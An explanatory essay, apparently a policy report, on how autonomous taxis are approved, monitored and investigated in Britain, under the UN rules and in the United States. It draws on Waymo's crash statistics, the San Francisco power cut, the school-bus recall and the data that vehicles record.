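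ISO 34503 separates the operational design domain (ODD) from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions the vehicle will meet where it works. If the ODD excludes snow and the town has 20 days of snow a year, those days are in the target domain but outside the ODD. The company then has to plan for 20 days without taxis, and for snow that starts while 50 taxis are carrying passengers.

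### How a vehicle leaves its domain

A car has to continually compare its surroundings with its operational design domain. Some limits are easy to check. Satellite positioning and the stored map show how far the car is from the edge of its area, and a rain sensor or the scatter in the lidar data gives a rough estimate of rainfall. Control room staff can add facts that the car can't sense, such as a procession due at noon.

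Other limits seem clear as written but are hard for a vehicle to detect. A rule against driving on black ice is of little use if the car detects the ice only when a wheel slides. Engineers can replace the rule with a condition that the car can measure, such as an air temperature above 3°C, but this will also keep the taxis off the road on many cold, dry mornings. In conditions unlike its training data, a learned perception system may wrongly report with high confidence that the road is empty. The software that checks the domain often depends on the same sensors as the software that drives, so fog that hides a pedestrian may also prevent the car from detecting that the fog is too thick.

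A gradual exit gives the car time. Let $r$ be the rainfall now, $L$ the limit, and $\dot r$ the rate at which the rain is getting heavier. The time left is

$$t_{\text{exit}} = \frac{L - r}{\dot r}$$

and the car should begin to withdraw when

$$t_{\text{exit}} \leq t_{\text{safe}} + m$$

where $t_{\text{safe}}$ is the time it needs to reach a safe stopping place and $m$ is a margin for error. With a limit of 5 mm per hour, rain at 3.5 and an increase of 0.5 each minute, the car has three minutes. If the nearest suitable car park is two minutes away and the margin is one minute, it should set off for the car park now. It should also not resume the moment the rain drops to 4.9, or it might stop and start all afternoon as showers pass.

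AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explanation of the new UN rules by a vehicle-security company, distinguishes features that rely on a fallback user, someone available to drive, from features that don't. With a fallback user, the system must check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody is there, or the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a safe and controlled state, which the UN texts call a mitigated risk condition.

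A car can leave its domain without warning, for example when a water main bursts or when a routing error puts it on a road it isn't cleared for, as happened to the Waymo on US 101. By the time the car detects the problem, it is already outside its domain and has to carry out the minimal risk manoeuvre in conditions its engineers didn't design it for. It therefore needs to be able to drive safely some way beyond the limits of its ODD. A taxi with a rainfall limit of 5 mm per hour, for instance, needs to be able to drive for several minutes in 8 mm per hour. To check this, an authority has to test the car outside its domain as well as inside it.

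### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, roughly a third of the city. Traffic lights went dark over a wide area. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, some long enough to hold up traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo gave its account a few days later. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers in California must, and they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But cars sometimes waited for a remote worker to confirm their decision before moving. The outage caused a surge of confirmation requests, the workers fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

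A hypothetical example shows how suddenly such a system can fail, even when nothing about the individual cars has changed. The remote workers can answer 1,200 requests an hour. On a normal day 300 arrive each hour, and each car waits a few seconds. If an outage raises the number to 1,100, the workers are busy but still keep up. At 1,500, the backlog grows by 300 every hour, so a car that asks for help after one hour waits 15 minutes, and one that asks after two hours waits half an hour.

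It is hard to say whether the Waymos had left their domain. Considered individually, they mostly had not, because they were designed to handle dark traffic signals and usually did. The problem was that a large number of cars needed help at once. None of the ten rows in the sample ODD covers the number of cars needing help. "Connectivity" comes closest, but a car can have a perfect data link when everyone in the control room is busy.

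The result could have been worse with a stricter ODD. The sample ODD excludes unlit streets at night, so a power cut after dark would take every taxi in the area out of its domain at once. Each would then look for a place to stop, which is a sensible minimal risk manoeuvre for one car, but a few hundred cars doing so together could block streets that fire engines needed.

Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it would also remove some human checks in the conditions where a wrong decision at a junction is most likely. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the remote workers corrected the cars rather than agreed with them, and Waymo didn't include that number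 in its account.

Before approving a driverless taxi service, an authority has to examine the cars and also ask how many remote workers are on duty, what the cars do if no worker answers, and how the company would clear its cars from the streets.

### The British route

Britain has divided these questions among several decisions. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out the main structure. It became law in May 2024, but most of it isn't yet in force. The Department for Transport expects the full framework to be in place in the second half of 2027. The imaginary taxi company would go through the framework as follows.

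1. Type approval. The Vehicle Certification Agency checks the design against technical, safety and environmental standards. Once the UN regulation on automated driving systems applies, the agency will use it at this stage, so type approval will extend to the driving system and the company's safety procedures.
2. The self-driving test. The taxi must have a feature that its maker intends to let it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene at once. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Perfection isn't required for either.
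3. Authorisation. If the taxi passes the test, the Secretary of State can authorise it for stated locations and circumstances and attach conditions, for example that the company keeps the software up to date. The authorisation also names an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or developer, which must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the test.
4. Operator licensing. If the taxi travels with no "user-in-charge", the Act's term for a person on board who could take control, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey and deal with problems that arise. This is the natural place to ask about remote staff and power cuts.
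5. In-use regulation. The government monitors the authorised vehicles, can demand data, and can impose sanctions or suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Separate inspectors investigate incidents to find causes rather than to assign blame. The Secretary of State must also report every year on how the whole fleet is performing.

The self-driving test does not cover the moment when a car hands control back to a user-in-charge. The Department for Transport leaves that to other parts of the framework, and it still has to consult on the details of authorisation.

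The division is practical because the company that builds a driving system is often not the one that runs the taxis. However, each body may assume that another has checked for a difficult problem. In San Francisco, the cars' cautious design and the size of the remote workforce were each defensible separately but failed in combination.

### The draft safety principles

The Secretary of State must have "particular regard" to a Statement of Safety Principles when deciding whether a vehicle passes the self-driving test. The government published a draft of ten principles on 17 June 2026. The principles are considerations to weigh, so a vehicle that does poorly on one doesn't automatically fail.

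The draft sets the standard at the level of careful and competent human drivers. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, had consulted on two alternatives, requiring vehicles to be as safe as a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some respondents to a later call for evidence wanted a standard above careful and competent, arguing that machines don't get tired and that the public will forgive them less. The Department for Transport replied that nobody had defined such a standard, and that going beyond the international rules would delay vehicles that could already be preventing injuries. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early British fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one, and collision figures would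 be available only after the authorisation decision they were meant to inform.

The principles therefore describe behaviour. Under principle 5, self-driving vehicles should behave predictably, which includes acting in ways that other road users understand and signalling their intentions clearly. The predictions that count are those of people near the vehicle, whom the principle protects; it does nothing for engineers or insurers. It covers both predictable and legible motion, so a taxi that brakes early for a pedestrian would do better under it than one that brakes late.

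It is less clear how an assessor would measure this. The Vehicle Certification Agency and the agency that runs Britain's driving tests have adapted the examiners' framework for human drivers into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. An experienced examiner can notice a car that hesitates or brakes oddly. But the examiner is only one observer, trained to read traffic, and may anticipate what a car will do when its behaviour would confuse a ten-year-old. A road test of an hour or so is also unlikely to include a sudden stop that occurs once in 100,000 miles.

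Under principle 9, vehicles should operate autonomously only within the limits they are designed for. They should recognise those limits and have a strategy ready when there is a risk of exceeding them. This means the car should act before it crosses the boundary, as the taxi does when it heads for the car park. The principle doesn't require the strategy to work for many cars at once. Principle 8, on interacting safely with emergency services, might apply to a fleet that blocked fire engines, though its wording concerns how a vehicle detects and responds to emergency services' instructions.

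### Why explainability is missing

None of the ten principles requires a vehicle to be explainable. The government had proposed leaving out explainability, cyber resilience and the ability to drive without human monitoring in its 2025 call for evidence. Of the 61 people and organisations who answered the question, 61% agreed with the approach, 26% disagreed and 13% didn't know.

These figures are weak evidence about explainability. A single question covered all three omissions, so respondents who cared only about hacking had to answer in the same way as those who cared only about explanations. The respondents were also self-selected. Of the 80 responses, 65 came from organisations, including nine from insurance and seven from vehicle developers or manufacturers, but none from universities or disability groups.

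The statement helps a minister judge whether a vehicle can drive safely and legally. The argument for leaving explainability out of it is that a vehicle can do both without anyone being able to explain how, so explanations belong with the rules on data, investigation and licensing. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, techUK, a trade association for technology companies, supports keeping the statement narrow. It has also asked the government to publish a map showing where the framework deals with each public concern, so that people don't mistake exclusion from the statement for a lack of protection.

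Those who wanted an explainability principle argued mainly that people need to understand why a vehicle acted as it did before they can trust it, according to the Department for Transport. They also feared that leaving the principle out would weaken ethical oversight of safety decisions and make it harder to check that vehicles treat different groups fairly. The fairness argument has some force. Under the draft, vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. If a fleet brakes later for wheelchair users, collision counts may take years to show it, but a study of what the network responds to might reveal it before anyone is hurt.

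The argument from public trust is weaker, because people easily accept placebo explanations and current driving models often produce text that doesn't match their driving. A one-line principle that vehicles "should be explainable" might have led companies to add spoken explanations to the dashboard. Investigators would gain more from a duty to keep the sensor data and the exact software. Leaving the principle out of this document is therefore defensible, provided that duty exists somewhere else. In its consultation paper, the government names the document that sets out its emerging approach to cyber security, but it says only that explainability is best dealt with elsewhere.

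By October 2026 the consultation had closed and officials were analysing the responses. Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. techUK expects the remaining consultation on the wider framework around the turn of the year.

### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules voted for the first global regulations on fully automated driving, with support from the European Union, China, Japan, Britain and the United States. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they would enter into force in roughly a month, but the legal notice for the type-approval regulation gives a longer timetable. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 vehicle agreement on 30 July, and the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than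 a fifth of them object within six months of the notice. Until then it is a draft, although officials already call it UN Regulation No. 185.

It will apply to cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Its general standard is safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, and manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces reports of the forum's sessions, a Japanese co-chair explains that the rules rely more on a company's management, safety case and reporting than on strict tests with a pass mark.

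A manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and correcting hazards from design to the end of service. If a test driver reports that a car braked for a shadow, the manufacturer must record the report, decide whether the braking was dangerous, and confirm that the repair worked. Auditors check whether the manufacturer follows these procedures.

The safety case is a structured argument of claims, reasons and evidence. The taxi company might claim that its car is acceptably safe in rain up to 5 mm per hour. It would argue that the car still detects pedestrians early enough to stop, and offer results from simulation, a wet test track and public roads. An assessor can challenge any part of the argument, for example by pointing out that the track tests used only adults in pale coats.

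The assessor must also examine the test methods. If simulated tyres grip a wet road better than real ones do, the simulated stopping distances will be too short, however many tests are run. The company must therefore show that its simulator is credible, for instance by repeating some of the track tests in it and comparing the stopping distances. Deciding how much testing is enough is a separate and harder problem.

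After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles and report to the authorities. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists critical and significant occurrences among the reportable events. Each vehicle must also carry a data storage system that records safety-relevant events.

A list of fixed tests would be easier to administer, but a manufacturer could train its network to pass them, and no list could include the chain across a car park or the teenager's foot under a wheel. The alternative's weakness is that assessors work largely from documents the manufacturer wrote. Some respondents to the British call for evidence objected to this and compared it unfavourably with the licensing of medicines and human drivers. Under the 1958 agreement, countries that apply a regulation accept one another's approvals, so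 a careless assessor in one country could let a vehicle into many others. The regulation sets competence requirements for approval authorities, but Britain's representative explained that these bind only the authority that grants an approval, not those that accept it.

Officials were already discussing amendments in October 2026, before the regulation was in force. Several of the papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs deal with problems familiar from the road:

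- A British paper on remote support raises the question of what a vehicle should do when help that it expects doesn't arrive. This is the San Francisco case almost exactly. The European Commission's proposals of 2 October include an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.
- Japan calls end-to-end models black boxes whose decisions are hard to inspect, to reproduce and to trace after an accident. It proposes that officials first identify the issues, then consider requirements specific to such models, and only then draft amendments.
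- Another British paper found requirements with no matching instructions for assessing them, and instructions for assessment with no matching requirement.
- Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety council want clearer rules for handing control to a person. Under their proposals, the system would reduce its own control gradually and bring the car to a mitigated risk condition if the person wasn't suitably engaged in time.
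- Japan also proposes a lamp that shows when a vehicle is driving itself. About 70% of people surveyed in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany supported an outward distinction of this kind.

An official guide to interpreting the regulation is also unfinished. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, cautions in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the rules are the start of a framework that will keep changing and don't amount to a final validation of the technology.

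The European Union adopted its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022 rather than wait for the UN regulation. The current consolidated version of these rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, dates from 24 March 2026.

### Self-certification and permits in the United States

No American federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale. Under the system Congress adopted in 1966, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall. The standards cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none includes a test of whether a machine can drive.

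Some of these standards were written for cars with a human driver, which creates difficulties for vehicles without pedals or a steering wheel. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes a project that reviewed 81 standards to determine how they apply to unconventional designs. This work removes obstacles to building such vehicles but doesn't add a check on how they drive.

The UN produced a second text, a global technical regulation, for countries like the United States that don't use type approval. Its content is much the same, including the safety management system and the safety case. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each participating country is expected to start its own process for taking some or all of the text into national law, and that a country that can't do so explains why in writing. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026),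 by the American law firm Sidley, notes that the text takes effect only through each country's own rule-making. The American vote in June therefore places no duty on Waymo or Tesla.

States grant permission to drive, and their rules differ widely. In California a company needs permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one, and for public deployment. The applicant states its ODD and must certify that the vehicle can't drive itself outside that domain. The California Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. The department's rules for driverless vehicles date from 2018, and it proposed a broad revision in April 2025.

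These permits are accreditation in the wider sense, though much of what the department receives is the company's own certification. The city where the cars operate has little say. In August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite complaints from city officials that the cars had obstructed fire crews. The department can also suspend a permit quickly. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a woman along the road, and the service stopped.

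Texas long required no special permit for a driverless car. A law passed in 2025 introduced a state authorisation for companies that run such vehicles commercially, based largely on the companies' own statements about their vehicles. Approval for the same taxi with the same software can therefore involve two agencies in one state but rest mainly on company declarations in another.

At the federal level, NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving. It began taking comments on 31 July 2026 and plans to continue for a year. The possible chapters cover topics including safety cases, remote assistance, behaviour after a crash and driverless deployment, and they overlap heavily with the UN regulation. But the guidance is voluntary, so a manufacturer could ignore all of it and still certify and sell the car.

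## How much evidence an approval needs and when it stops holding

An authority that approves a vehicle based on a safety case has to decide whether the evidence supports the company's claim. It also has to decide how long the approval lasts, because the company will keep changing the software and may send the vehicle to new cities.

### A small safety case

Suppose the imaginary taxi company wants permission to drive on lit streets on rainy nights, at up to 30 mph. Its main claim is that the taxi will avoid hitting pedestrians at least as well as a careful and competent driver. The company might support this with four smaller claims.

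| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A. The taxi can stop within 25 metres | It covers about 7 metres before the brakes act and 18 while braking | 200 braking runs on a wet track |
| B. It detects a pedestrian in plain view at 35 metres | This leaves 10 metres to spare | Track tests with dummies in dark and pale clothes |
| C. The tests cover the situations the town will produce (weakest step) | Engineers took the scenarios from recorded drives and varied them | 500,000 simulated encounters |
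| D. The taxi drives in town as it did in the tests | Detection and braking distances match | 300,000 miles with a safety driver, 6,000 of them in night rain |

An assessor can check A and B by repeating the measurements. C is the weakest step because it concerns everything the engineers left out. If none of the recorded drives included a man lying in the road after a fall, none of the half-million simulated encounters will include one, and running five million variations won't add one.

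HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), which an engineering consultancy and its partners wrote for the Department for Transport, would require the company to justify this step by showing that its scenarios are a large enough sample of foreseeable events, well spread across their combinations. The consultancy also recommends recording failures that happened to do no harm, such as a car failing to detect a pedestrian who stays on the kerb. Such failures are much more common than collisions, so they reveal a flaw sooner.

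### What each kind of test can show

In simulation, engineers can run thousands of encounters too dangerous to stage, change one thing at a time, and rerun real crashes with a different driver. Waymo reports that when it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. In January 2026, one of its taxis hit a child who ran into the street near her school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), the company said that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The last figure comes from the company's peer-reviewed model of a human driver. It may be right, but it can't be checked by observation because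 no human was driving.

A test track has real tyres, brakes and rain, but the pedestrians are dummies and engineers can stage only a few encounters. Public roads also have real traffic, but the safety driver tends to take over at the most informative moments, so engineers need a simulation to estimate what the car would have done. Only fleet records show what happens when nobody is at the wheel, and they become available after the vehicle has been approved.

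Most respondents to the Department for Transport's question about evidence wanted test results, and many thought real-world tests were the most valuable. Several accepted that companies can't always do enough real-world tests, and some suggested testing in simulation first, then on a track, then on the road. Combining the methods makes sense because they have different weaknesses. But if engineers base both the simulator and track scenarios on the same recorded drives, the results will agree and both methods will miss the same things.

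### How little a clean record proves

Deaths are rare per mile, so even a long record without one proves less than people tend to expect. Suppose each mile carries the same small chance $\lambda$ of a fatal crash, independently of the others. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is

$$(1-\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\lambda n}$$

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a long clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

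$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles. If a fleet had driven that far without a fatal crash, the upper limit on its fatal crash rate would be 3 divided by 56.7 million, or about 5.3 per 100 million miles. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American figure for human drivers has been about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. Even with no fatal crashes over that distance, the cars could still be about four times as deadly as human drivers.

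If 2% of those miles were in night rain, the fleet would have driven only 1.13 million miles in it, and the limit for those conditions would be about 265 per 100 million miles, roughly 200 times the human average. Human drivers are also more dangerous on wet nights, though surely not 200 times more. The limit shows only which rates the record can't rule out, not how dangerous the cars are likely to be.

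Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this problem well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They took the death rate for human drivers as 1.09 per 100 million miles and calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

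By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million the calculation requires. But the calculation assumes no fatal crashes. A single one in 275 million miles would raise the upper limit on the fatal crash rate from about 1.1 to 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, saying it still has too few miles to detect a difference.

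Researchers therefore count more common outcomes. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates are involved in about 21 crashes with a serious injury or death per 100 million miles, so a difference shows up much sooner. Using these crashes to draw conclusions about deaths means assuming that deaths fall roughly in proportion to serious injuries. That assumption is reasonable for familiar kinds of crash, but less so for a new kind of failure, such as stopping on a freeway.

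### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction | Range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 79–85% |
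| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 77–85% |

The published rates imply about 3, 183 and 80 Waymo crashes respectively. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from those counts, treating the human rates as exact. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the reductions, but bias in the comparison could.

The company did this analysis itself, although its methods have passed peer review and it publishes the data. It chose to raise the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, which is still large.

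Another objection is that Waymo's cars often have nobody inside to be hurt. Jang found that 52% of the driverless cars in federal crash reports were empty. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, their figure rose to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, because having nobody in the car doesn't prevent a crash.

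It matters for an approval which human drivers a fleet is compared with. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, whereas the British standard is a careful and competent driver. A fleet could beat Waymo's benchmark easily and still fall short of the British standard. Waymo would like to compare its vehicles with unimpaired drivers, but nobody knows how many miles those drivers cover.

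The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports the overall results of the 50-million-mile study by Teoh and colleagues, in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The 68% figure is based on 64 Waymo crashes, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. In San Francisco, the reduction in police-reportable crashes was 35%, whereas Waymo claims a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. The two figures measure different outcomes over different periods, and Waymo also adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

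*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises a study of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, other people made nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. That is 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than for human drivers of recent models with modern safety features. Claims are useful evidence because they don't depend on a company's own description of a crash. But with only two injury claims, the true reduction in such claims could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%.

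Companies' descriptions of crashes are a weakness of the federal crash reports. Jang had a language model read them and judge which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model reached the same answer in only 7. In 512 crashes, the company had named a police agency elsewhere in the form, but at least 237 of the descriptions didn't mention the police. A researcher who relied on the descriptions to pick out the serious crashes would miss some and make the vehicles look safer than they are. IIHS considers the present system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, partly because companies don't have to report their mileage.

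### Other companies and other cities

Waymo's record is no evidence that another company's taxis are safe, because those taxis have different sensors, software and remote staff. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles. Neither company published its mileage, so outsiders can't tell whether those counts are high or low for the distance driven.

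A safety record in one city is also limited evidence about safety in another. IIHS found that Waymos had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but 4% more in Austin, where the service had just begun. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin over 21 million miles, so the early result was probably partly due to the small sample.

A small sample can just as easily make a company look safer than it is. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles without one. By the rule for clean records, this excludes only rates above 0.35 per million miles. The human rate there is 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone doesn't show that Waymo's rate is lower.

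Insurers have to set a price in a new city anyway, and they do so by mixing the city's own record with the average of the other cities. In a simplified version of Jang's model, the weight on the city's own record is

$$Z = \frac{N\tau^2}{N\tau^2 + 1}$$

Here $N$ is roughly the number of crashes in the city so far, and $\tau$ is how much cities typically differ (0.2 means by about 20%). If $\tau$ is 0.2 and the city has had 25 crashes, $Z$ is one half. If the city's own rate is then 8 crashes per million miles and the average across cities is 5, the estimate is about 6.3, because the model averages the logarithms of the two rates. Before the first crash, $Z$ is close to zero and the estimate comes almost entirely from the average across cities.

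When Jang fitted the full model to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities, the weights on each city's own data were between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of each estimate came from other places, even in cities where Waymo has operated for years. Jang also tried to teach a program which cities resemble one another, but calculated that a company would need to operate in about twelve cities before anyone could tell whether this helps.

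An authority can be stricter than an insurer, because an insurer only has to be right on average. HORIBA MIRA argues that an authority shouldn't approve a vehicle for a route in Milton Keynes after tests in Greenwich and Coventry alone, and that much of the testing should take place on the route itself. That may be too much to ask of a company that already operates in many cities, but even such a company's record can leave out some conditions. None of the cities in Waymo's figures gets appreciable snow, so those figures are no evidence about how its cars would cope with a Minneapolis winter.

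### New software and changed traffic

An approval can also go out of date in the city it covers. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week in late 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). At that rate, software in use for eleven weeks covers about 22 million miles. Driving that far without a fatal crash would rule out only fatal crash rates above 14 per 100 million miles. Waymo now accumulates miles faster. It added about 92 million in its four oldest markets in the first half of 2026, but 275 million miles would still take about 18 months, and the company would have replaced the software several times by then.

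Waymo's published figures combine all its versions. The company notes that researchers do the same when studying automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers. Combining versions is fine for assessing whether a technology has helped so far, but an authority needs to know whether next week's version is safe. Past miles are evidence of that only if the update made nothing important worse, and Waymo relies on a separate internal review before each release to determine this.

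Traffic can change while the software stays the same. A town might fill up with electric scooters, or pedestrians might learn that autonomous taxis always yield and start stepping out when the taxis are closer. Traffic also varies by season, so a company that tests its taxis only in July will not encounter school buses.

Some respondents to the British call for evidence wanted authorities to reassess vehicles periodically and to re-authorise them after major changes. Deciding what counts as major is difficult, because retraining a network can slightly alter its behaviour in every situation, and a small change to one component can cause a failure in another. But a full review of every update would delay urgent repairs. A sensible compromise would let companies release repairs quickly, provided they repeat a fixed set of tests on the whole vehicle each time and report the results.

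### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, the company released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the combination led cars that had stopped for a school bus to misclassify themselves as blocking it and drive on while the stop arm was still out. If a safety case had included the claim that the cars stay stopped for school buses, a change to a different part of the software would have made that claim false.

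The new version reached most cars in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers noticed that the cars were passing buses more often, and found the cause. Meanwhile an Atlanta television station had shown a Waymo driving around a school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives media reports as the reason. Waymo installed a repair in all its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

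Monitoring had worked fairly well so far, since the company had found a subtle fault within weeks and corrected it throughout the fleet without a collision. But its cars kept illegally passing school buses. The Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, by which time the district had counted 24 since the start of the school year. Children were visible in seven of the first 22 videos, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026).

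The district had also issued more than 7,000 citations to human drivers for passing school buses, and an assistant police chief acknowledged that Waymo's share was very small. He objected that Waymo kept getting citations, while about 98% of cited drivers didn't get a second one. The comparison is a little unfair because a whole fleet meets far more buses than any one driver does. A fair comparison would divide violations by encounters with buses, but neither the district nor the company has published the number of encounters for Austin. Still, the cited drivers apparently changed their behaviour, and Waymo's repair was supposed to have changed the behaviour of every car at once.

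The district had offered to help test the repair. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a four-hour session in early December with two Waymos and seven buses, after which the cars committed two or three more violations. By the rule for clean records, even 100 flawless encounters with stopped buses that day would have excluded only failure rates above 3%. A fleet that fails once in 1,000 encounters would have about a 90% chance of passing such a test, yet would fail several times a week if it met a few thousand stopped buses in that time.

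At least one later violation had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo correctly stopped for a bus in Austin and asked a remote worker whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's repair changed how the car's software handles blocking buses, so it could not have prevented this. As with the San Francisco power cut, checking only the cars would not have revealed the problem.

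In November 2025 the district demanded that Waymo stop operating at the times when pupils travel. This temporary restriction of the ODD would have been simple, and it would have protected the children while engineers looked for any remaining causes. Waymo refused. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had stopped or planned to, but NHTSA didn't order it to stop.

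On 6 November 2026, nearly a year after the repair, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into whether the recall had worked. It noted that most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the repair was complete. No car had hit a child, so injury statistics could not have revealed the problem. It came to light largely because the buses had cameras. Most crossings have none, so a fleet that edged past waiting pedestrians could do so unnoticed for much longer. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March 2026, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

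## Reconstructing a harmful decision

The cameras on Austin's school buses showed Waymos driving past, but they couldn't show why. To explain the incident of 12 January 2026, investigators also needed the car's data and a record of its exchange with the remote worker in Michigan. How much anyone can find out about a harmful decision depends on what the vehicle and its operator stored.

### What a vehicle records

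An event data recorder stores speed, braking and similar measurements from the few seconds around a crash. Every new car registered in the European Union since July 2024 has needed one. American law doesn't require manufacturers to install a recorder, but it specifies what one must store. For years the requirement covered the last five seconds before the crash, and in December 2024 NHTSA extended this to 20 seconds for future models. A recorder usually saves its data only after an airbag fires or the car's speed changes abruptly. Hitting a pedestrian may not trigger a recording, because a pedestrian is much lighter than a car.

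A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) logs whether the driver or the automated system was in control. UN Regulation No. 157, which has applied to automated lane-keeping systems since January 2021, requires one. The DSSAD records when the lane-keeping system was on or off, when it signalled the driver to take over, when it began an emergency or minimal risk manoeuvre, and when it detected a collision. The DSSAD doesn't have to store images or a list of the objects the car had detected.

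Developers' own logs can include the raw camera and lidar data, the detected objects, the paths the software predicted for them, the plan it chose and the software version. Investigators need these records most, but companies largely decide how much to keep and for how long. If a remote worker took part, investigators also need the images the worker received, how long they took to arrive and the worker's answer.

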